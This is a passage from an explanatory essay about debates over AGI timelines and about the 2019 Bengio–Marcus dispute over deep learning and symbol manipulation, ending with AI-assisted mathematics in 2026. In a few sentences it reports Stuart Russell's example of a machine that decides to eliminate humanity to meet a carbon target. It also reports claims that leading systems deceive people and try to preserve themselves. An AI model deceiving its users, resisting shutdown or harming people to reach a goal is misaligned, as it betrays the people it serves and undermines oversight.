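Scott Alexander objected to the words "scam" and "lie". He thought Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar who was trying to scam people and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased like everyone else. Taylor replied that she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying, but that he had run a pyramid scheme either way.

Alexander developed his objection in an essay called "Against Lie Inflation". People can deceive others deliberately, mislead them unintentionally, or be completely honest, and he wanted to use "lie" only for deliberate deception. He argued that if the word also covered unintentional misleading, people would use it against their enemies and excuse the same fault in their friends, and everyone would be angrier. Another blogger replied that an accusation can be true even if it makes people angry. Alexander answered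 that he was discussing how to define a word, and that people may choose a definition for its consequences, just as the designers of a programming language might drop a rule about semicolons because too many programmers would forget it. Alexander had the stronger case, since most readers take "scam" to imply an intention that Taylor said she was not alleging, but this dispute about definitions has no bearing on whether the forecasts were biased.

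His other objection was that somebody could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards *late* dates. Several commenters gave reasons for such a bias. One was that researchers who remembered the AI winters feared for their funding if another bubble burst, so a distant date was the respectable one. Another was that a researcher who says AGI is far away but today's AI will transform business gets most of the benefits of hype without having to defend an extraordinary claim. Taylor accepted that there was pressure towards the mainstream view, and thought it could be weighed along with the other pressures.

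One commenter found a more precise disagreement in a draft document of Taylor's. Taylor was 99% sure that training a human-level AI would take more than 10,000 times as many simulated lifetimes as AlphaZero had needed games of Go. The commenter put the chance at about 50%, and saw little support for her confidence beyond the fact that a life contains far more information than a game. The number of lifetimes needed mattered more to the forecast than anybody's motives, and neither Taylor nor the commenter could measure it in 2019.

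### What a motive can and cannot show

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within 20 years, and a laboratory then announces that it will. A laboratory with no financial interest might say this 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, so its announcement should raise your estimate to 69%. A laboratory that needs investors might still say it 90% of the time when it is true, but 60% of the time when it is false, so your estimate should rise only to 27%. If the laboratory would make the announcement regardless, your estimate should stay at 20%. The laboratory's motive is a reason to discount its announcement and look for other evidence, but it does not make AGI less likely than you thought before.

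One way to detect a bias is to compare people who have the motive with people who don't. A 2012 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that the groups working on AGI gave the earliest answers. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), points out that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI and were the most eager to reply. When he asked a broader group of specialists, AI researchers gave a median of 2061 and roboticists 2065.

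The people most committed to AGI expected it sooner, but this could be because people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it. Walsh also surveyed people who had read an online article about a poker program. They had nothing to gain from an early date, and their median forecast for human-level AI was 2039.

The larger surveys fit Taylor's theory badly. Answers were confidential, so nobody could use them to raise money, and 82% of the 2016 respondents worked at universities. The theory might explain why 73% of executives expected AGI within ten years, but not why the researchers' dates were so much later. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the question to 49 people from the 2016 survey. The group's combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076 during three years of enthusiasm about deep learning, although with so few people this could be chance.

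A better test is to compare the forecasts with what later happened. The 2016 survey also asked about narrower milestones. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about four of these should have happened by January 2022 if the forecasts were right. Two did, which is within the range of chance. One was beating people at a standard set of Atari video games, which respondents had expected in late 2033 and DeepMind announced in March 2020. The other, beating top poker players, came two years early. These results show no consistent bias towards early or late dates.

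Moderate biases would be hard to detect because forecasts depend so much on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, some respondents were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their answer was 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance for particular years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

### A case against early dates on the merits

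Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risk that future technology will cause vast suffering, had already argued against early dates without discussing anyone's motives. In *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), he disputed the view that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. If it were that close, he would expect to see groundbreaking results all the time, such as a program that learned one game and could then play many others well. He saw no results comparable to AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, which had not impressed him much either.

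Progress might still speed up, but Baumann doubted it would speed up enough. He argued that AI systems could not greatly accelerate research until they were already highly intelligent. Technologies that attract steady investment, such as cars and computers, usually improve smoothly, and he expected this to be especially true of intelligence if it consists of many separate skills. He also thought more money would not help much if talented researchers were scarce, and mentioned the argument that an AI winter was coming.

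People often defended the 10% estimate for AGI within ten years by saying that nobody knows enough to go lower. Baumann replied that the same reasoning would give a 10% chance to advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe and a collapse of the financial system. If thirty independent events each had that chance, the probability of at least one within ten years would be 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰), which is hard to reconcile with how rarely such events happen. He put the chance of AGI in that period at no more than 1 to 2%.

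One reader replied that Baumann had overlooked the tenfold annual growth in computing power. Another, Matthew, gave AGI at least a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, though he defined it more loosely, as a system about as good as people at nearly every precisely specified task. He agreed with Baumann that intelligence was a collection of skills, but thought nearly all of them improved with more computation. He offered to bet that within a decade AI would do high-school mathematics and write news articles that readers couldn't tell from a journalist's. A third commenter didn't dispute those forecasts, but thought the hard part of AGI was coordinating the skills, as a company executive has to.

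Matthew's prediction about mathematics came true years before his deadline, and his account of why progress would continue has held up much better than Baumann's expectation that it would stay gradual. Baumann's ten-year forecast runs until late 2028, so it could still come true. But within two years of his post, GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a few examples, which is close to the kind of transfer he had been waiting for.

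Researchers who agreed that human-level AI was far off still disagreed about its dangers. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested it would take about 80 years, longer than most researchers expected, but he wanted work on controlling it to start immediately. In one of his examples, a machine told to restore the carbon dioxide in the air to its pre-industrial level decides to get rid of the human population. Melanie Mitchell replied in the *New York Times* that October. She also thought such machines were far off, but she didn't believe that one could be intelligent enough to outwit humanity while lacking the common sense to see what people had meant. She was more worried about the failures and misuse of existing systems.

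### The dates since 2019

People soon made bolder forecasts in public. In May 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would arrive by 2029, and Marcus challenged him to bet $100,000 on it, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. Researchers' forecasts hardly changed until ChatGPT came out. In the 2022 survey, the date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2060, one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that when 2,778 researchers were surveyed in October 2023, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

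A newer panel used a definition that is stricter in one respect. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals at nearly every non-physical task, in every non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of a person. In April and May 2026, the typical expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the expert saw a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, which is 20 years after Taylor's essay. The organisation she described had said that AGI by then was *probable*, which the typical expert would still consider overconfident but not absurd.

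Forecasts for particular abilities sometimes changed when the dates for AGI barely did. The researchers surveyed in 2019 expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner than the 2016 group had, including proving theorems fit for leading mathematics journals. They gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, 25 years earlier than the 2016 group's date, but the two groups' dates for AGI were almost the same.

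One of the 2026 panel's forecasts looked too cautious within weeks. The experts were forecasting the longest software task that an AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the typical expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours in 2030. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

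A commenter who had discussed Taylor's essay in 2019 returned to it six years later and admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic effects. The commenter thought AI's boosters had been right that people underrated it, even if "AGI" was the wrong word and some of the boosters' arguments were bad.

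## What did Bengio and Marcus disagree about in December 2019?

Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debated in Montreal on 23 December 2019. They disagreed about whether engineers had to build symbol manipulation into a machine or could expect a neural network to learn something like it, but they agreed about much of what machines could not yet do. Twelve days earlier, Bengio had told NeurIPS, the conference formerly called NIPS, what he thought existing methods lacked, and his list resembled the one Marcus had published almost two years before.

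### Bengio's System 2

In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio (2019) borrowed two terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast, intuitive and unconscious thinking, and System 2 is slow, deliberate and logical. TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) reports Bengio's example of a driver who can chat with passengers in a familiar neighbourhood but has to concentrate on street signs in a new one. Bengio thought that deep learning so far did only System 1, and that a bigger network with more data would not be enough. He thought deep learning still lacked generalisation outside the training data, compositionality and an understanding of causes, and cited Lake and Baroni's experiments as evidence. He noted that people can combine ideas they have never seen together, for example by using a car's headrest to break a window and escape.

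Bengio wanted to fill these gaps by extending deep learning, starting with *attention*, the mechanism that determines which other words a transformer such as GPT-2 draws on. Each item in the network's memory has a *key*, which works like a name, and a *value*. The network produces a *query*, scores how well the query matches each key, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

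Suppose the memory holds the value 7 under the key x and 2 under y, and the query scores 4 against x and 0 against y. The weights are e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 0.982 and 0.018, so the output is 0.982 × 7 + 0.018 × 2 = 6.91. Replacing the 7 with 50 changes the output to 49.1, even if the network has never processed a 50, because the weights depend on the keys and not on the values. An ordinary program would return exactly 50, but training can adjust soft weights like these a little at a time, which it can't do with an all-or-nothing choice.

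Bengio wanted networks to pass on the key along with the value, so that the part receiving a 7 would also receive a key identifying what the 7 was the value of. This is close to what Marcus called binding a variable. Bengio also included "Manipulating variables, instances, references & indirection" in a list of things he wanted from symbolic AI. Two months later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus defined the core of symbol manipulation as variables, instances, bindings and operations.

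Bengio's second ingredient was modular networks. In a design called Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, several modules work mostly on their own and exchange information through attention. He hoped such a network could handle new situations by recombining its existing modules, and he reported that the design generalised better outside the training data.

He also had an idea about learning causes. He suggested that when the world changes, it is usually because something has acted on only a few causes. Putting on sunglasses, for example, is a single change that alters almost everything a person sees. A learner whose model divides the world up correctly should therefore have little to relearn.

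For example, suppose a network models altitude and temperature in one country, with ten bands for each, and is then applied to a more mountainous country. Altitude affects temperature, not the other way round. A model that predicts temperature from altitude has 9 free numbers for how common each altitude is (the tenth follows, because they add up to 100%) and 90 for how common each temperature is at each altitude. Only the first 9 need to change, whereas a model that predicts altitude from temperature has to relearn all 99. The first model will therefore adapt faster, and its speed is a clue that altitude is the cause.

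This avoids Pearl's objection, which applied to learners that only observe a world in which nobody intervenes. But it needs data from before and after a change, and researchers normally shuffle their data together. Bengio complained that shuffling destroys this information. Marcus wrote that he was sympathetic to this work but did not think it would be enough.

Bengio wanted some of the abilities of symbolic AI but not its methods. He thought handwritten rules could not scale or cope with uncertainty. TechTalks reports that when an audience member called his proposal a "hybrid", he said he was not combining symbolic and connectionist AI.

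### The debate in Montreal

The debate took place on the evening of 23 December at Mila, the research institute that Bengio directed, and Vincent Boucher of Montreal.AI moderated. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022) quotes Marcus's argument that "expecting a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning is unrealistic" and Bengio's view that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework".

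The conversation followed a year of quarrelling on Twitter, but *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* called it "remarkably civil". Bengio talked about networks that could pass variables by name, and Marcus welcomed this as a standard technique of symbol manipulation. Marcus also wanted to keep deep learning, because operations on variables don't explain how a machine learns anything. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reports that they found common ground on hybrid systems and differed over terminology and the history of the methods. If so, they probably meant different things by "hybrid", because Bengio had rejected the word less than two weeks earlier.

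Bengio and Marcus also had a real disagreement about how much knowledge to build into a machine. Bengio accepted convolution, because an engineer can specify it in "three lines of code", but he was wary of adding much more. Marcus replied that he wouldn't worry about the amount. He wrote afterwards that more than 90% of the human genome is active in the development of the brain, so evolution has evidently built in much more than that. He thought researchers should ask which built-in knowledge best prepares a machine to learn, and he suggested starting with space, time and causality.

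The genome is weak evidence for this. It shows that a brain takes a lot of instructions to build, but not that any of them contain knowledge about objects or causes. Marcus's experiments with infants are more relevant, although seven-month-old babies have already had time to learn. Bengio gave his reasons for preferring simple assumptions in a lecture the following February, *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing* (2020). He said that every learner needs assumptions, and that powerful ones can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs. But he thought evolution was more likely to find simple assumptions, and that they were useful in more situations. This puts him somewhere between Marcus and Sutton, who wanted researchers to build in only methods of discovery.

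A year later, Marcus said he and Bengio had discussed whether "big data and deep learning alone" were enough to reach AGI, according to Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020). This overstates their disagreement, because Bengio had told NeurIPS shortly before the debate that more data and larger models were not enough. In *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*, the viewer gigasquid (2020) better described Bengio's position as the view that deep learning could achieve general AI "through its own paradigm".

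### What counts as deep learning?

Whether Bengio's plan stayed within that paradigm depends on how the paradigm is defined, which the two men argued about over the Christmas holidays. The organisers' page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, lists the exchange. Marcus published a post-mortem subtitled *The Deep Learning Pivot* on 26 December, and Bengio answered the same day. Marcus replied on the 27th with *A research program is not a set of techniques*, Bengio posted his own definition of deep learning, and Marcus responded again on New Year's Day.

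At least four definitions of deep learning were in circulation. LeCun's, from the 2018 Twitter exchange, covered anything that learns non-linear functions by following gradients. Marcus often used the multilayer perceptron as his example because a textbook had called it the quintessential deep learning model. In MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020), Marcus recalled Bengio saying that deep learning's only commitment was to be based on the brain. His opponent in that debate, Danny Lange of the software company Unity, said almost the opposite. Lange compared imitating the brain to building a mechanical horse, and thought the important thing was that the system learn its own concepts instead of getting them from engineers.

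A network that learned by backpropagation to store values under names would, like the Fizz-Buzz system, be deep learning by LeCun's definition and a hybrid by Marcus's. If it reasoned well, each side could claim to have won the dispute, even if they agreed on every fact about the network.

Marcus had reason to say that deep learning was a research programme with its own beliefs. In 2015 Hinton had compared symbols to the "luminiferous aether", which nineteenth-century physicists wrongly thought light needed to travel. Someone who says that and later gives networks variables has changed position, even if the technique is still called deep learning. But the objection is weaker against Bengio, who had called for complex reasoning in 2015 and never promised that the multilayer perceptron would be enough.

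A reader who reviewed Marcus's paper in *Gary Marcus* was puzzled that he listed neurosymbolic systems as alternatives to deep learning, since most people would consider them part of it. Marcus also counted AlphaGo as a hybrid, because it combined networks with a search through a tree of possible moves and played worse without the search. By that standard, a hybrid had already produced deep learning's most famous success before the dispute began. This supports his claim that hybrids work but weakens his complaint that the field had neglected them. Another of his examples combined BERT with a formal system for binding variables. A commenter pointed out that a conference had rejected the paper about this system, partly because of an unfair comparison with its competitor.

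To settle the argument about words, Marcus proposed examining a successful network to see whether its parts correspond to variables, bindings and operations. He wrote that if they do, symbol manipulation and neural networks have both won, and if none do, symbol manipulation has lost. This is better than his 1998 position, under which nearly any successful network could count as symbol manipulation, because here he specifies what would prove him wrong.

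The two men's forecasts were also close. Marcus bet that any robust system would have some mechanism for binding variables. In their written exchange, Bengio bet that "deep learning variants can achieve the form of symbolic-like computation" that people perform, with human limitations such as trouble with sentences nested more than a few levels deep. A network that learned to bind variables would fit both forecasts, and Marcus would be wrong only in his further bet that engineers have to supply the machinery or the knowledge.

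Both sides could quote Kahneman in their support. At a conference in February 2020 he said that "System 2 does involve certain manipulation of symbols". In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) took this as support for combining the two approaches. But he also said that System 1 "certainly knows language", which many symbolists would have denied. At a second Montreal debate in December 2020, he warned that the idea of two systems might have been adopted "more than it should have been".

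### Marcus's four steps

LeCun had told Marcus to stop criticising deep learning without offering an alternative. Marcus answered in February 2020 with *The Next Decade in AI*, which set out four requirements for what he called robust intelligence, the ability to apply knowledge reliably in new situations. The requirements were a hybrid architecture, a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, the ability to reason with this knowledge, and *cognitive models*, or running records of who and what is present and how things change.

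Marcus thought that language models kept no record of the situation being described to them, whereas a person who hears that a shelf holds two books and that a friend has added another pictures three. Meena, a Google chatbot trained on the equivalent of about 341,000 books, named the same band as both its favourite and its least favourite within a few lines.

The best evidence that symbols could do better came from Cyc, a project Doug Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. Given the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about what each character believed and when. But people had translated the plot into logic by hand, and the project had taken thousands of person-years. Marcus admitted that the payoff had not been compelling. He wanted a machine that could read the story and build its own model of it, but neither camp had one in 2020.

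Marcus's description of what was missing has held up better than his account of how to get it. Leading models can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and keep notes on them, as they do in ARC-AGI-3, and this requires something like a cognitive model. They learned to do this from text and practice, without being given the starting framework for space, time and causality that Marcus strongly suspected was a prerequisite for serious progress.

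### Where the three men went

Marcus has kept making the same argument. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in *Nautilus* in March 2022, warned that scaling laws were only observed regularities and might not last. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he presented hybrids as a middle way between the two traditions. He later told a technology podcast that "Current AI is mostly like system one", and that it still failed at abstraction, at reasoning and at keeping track of individuals (TWiT's *Debating AI's Future*). In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that the newest models did better because they could run ordinary computer code, which is symbol manipulation.

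LeCun came to agree with Marcus that language models would not lead to human-level AI, but they still disagreed about what to do instead. In a 2022 interview with ZDNet, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, LeCun said that most current approaches would never lead to true intelligence. He thought fully autonomous cars might be possible without common sense, but said "you're going to have to engineer the hell out of it". He expected a better solution from systems that understood how the world works. He also said that Marcus had "never contributed anything to AI". Marcus replied in another interview, *AI critic Gary Marcus*, that LeCun was finally coming round to things Marcus had said years earlier.

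That was only half true, because LeCun still doubted that symbol manipulation was the way forward. He wanted networks that learn a model of the physical world, for example from video, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta (formerly Facebook) to start a company that builds them. His change of emphasis therefore supports the claim that language models are insufficient, but not the claim that deep learning is insufficient.

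Bengio was still pursuing System 2 deep learning in August 2021, when AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021) summarised his latest lecture on it. In *Yoshua Bengio wants neural nets that reason*, he wrote that recent advances had come largely from brute force and that something was still missing, but he remained confident that neural networks could supply it. "Humans also use some kind of neural nets in their brains," he said in Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through* (2022). LeCun agreed with him that there was no reason deep learning systems could not reason.

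Bengio then began to worry more about AI's possible harms than its limitations. In June 2023, at the end of a public debate in Toronto about whether AI threatens human survival, he said he would move his research towards safety or harmless uses such as healthcare (FIPA's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI*). LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against him. LeCun told The Hub that bad people with powerful AI would face a larger number of good people with more money and more powerful AI.

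Bengio now leads research at LawZero, an organisation developing what he calls Scientist AI. The announcement of a 2025 talk, *AI at a Defining Moment*, mentions growing evidence that leading systems deceive people and try to preserve themselves. According to Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, Scientist AI is meant to give honest and reliable predictions. Marcus had asked for reliability too, but mainly because he thought unreliable systems didn't understand anything. Bengio worries that a system might understand very well and still be untrustworthy.

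### Are today's systems hybrids?

Marcus bases his claim of vindication on the tools that models now use. When a language model has to multiply 48 by 367, it can send the problem to a calculator, which returns 17,616. Calculators and programming languages such as Python work by symbol manipulation.

The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a useful way of sorting such combinations in February 2020, and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe it.

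| Type | How the network and the symbols fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary network takes in and puts out symbols, such as words | Machine translation |
| 2 | A network works with a symbolic problem solver | AlphaGo |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic system do different jobs and exchange results | One part recognises objects, another answers questions about them |
| 4 | Symbolic knowledge goes into the training examples | A network that learns algebra from solved problems |
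| 5 | Logical rules become penalties in the error that training reduces | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | The network itself carries out true symbolic reasoning | No complete example in 2020 |

A language model with a calculator belongs to the third type. Without tools, the same model belongs to the first, though d'Avila Garcez and Lamb admit that some people would find it a stretch to call that type a hybrid. When the model reasons at length in words before answering, it may be approaching the sixth type, but nobody can tell from its answers alone, which is why Marcus wanted to look inside the model.

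*Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) goes further and argues that neural networks are themselves a kind of hybrid symbol system. That may be a helpful way to think about networks, but it can't settle the dispute in Marcus's favour, because if every network is already a hybrid, the claim that AI needs hybrids gives engineers no reason to do anything differently.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

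Mathematics is a good test because neural networks were supposed to be worst at exact reasoning. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

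On 4 December six more papers disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. An internal OpenAI model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reported that the main result has a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

Lean works purely by manipulating symbols. Marcus described the rule in his copying puzzle as f(x) = x + 0, which his network could not extend to odd numbers. In Lean, a one-line proof establishes that n + 0 = n for every whole number n. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb explain that this is hard for a learner because it would in theory have to see all numbers to be sure that something is true of all of them, while a single example is enough to learn that something is true of at least one number. Mathematics is full of statements about all numbers or all shapes,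 so a checker that handles them exactly is very valuable.

On Marcus's reading, the results are therefore a success for hybrid systems. The network suggests a proof, and Lean, a symbolic program with no learned weights, checks that every step follows. The three withdrawn papers show why this check is useful, since a network can make a sign error that Lean would reject. AlphaGo similarly used a network to suggest moves and a search to examine them.

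Bengio's prediction fits the results at least as well. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, found that only about 45% of the October papers came with checkable code, leaving around 400 without it. Lean had existed for more than a decade without solving these problems. It can confirm that a proof is correct, but the hard part was finding one, and a neural network did that. Human mathematicians also use Lean, and people don't take this as proof that their brains contain a symbolic module.

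The second reading is stronger on the question Bengio and Marcus debated. Marcus thought it unrealistic to expect a single kind of architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning, but a model that finds new proofs handles a great deal of both. Marcus has the better argument about trust, because mathematicians can accept a Lean proof without trusting the network that wrote it, as long as they check that the theorem it proves is the one they meant.

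OpenAI could further test the two readings by giving its model the same problems with and without Lean and other programs, both in training and afterwards. Researchers had already compared AlphaGo with and without its search. If OpenAI's model solved nearly as many problems without the programs, they would be a convenience. If it solved far fewer, Marcus would have a real case that its success depended on combining a network with symbolic programs, at least in mathematics. But mathematics, like Fizz-Buzz, suits symbolic programs unusually well. No equivalent of Lean exists for checking whether a kettle will leak or a friend is joking, so in such cases a model has to rely mostly on what its network has learned.
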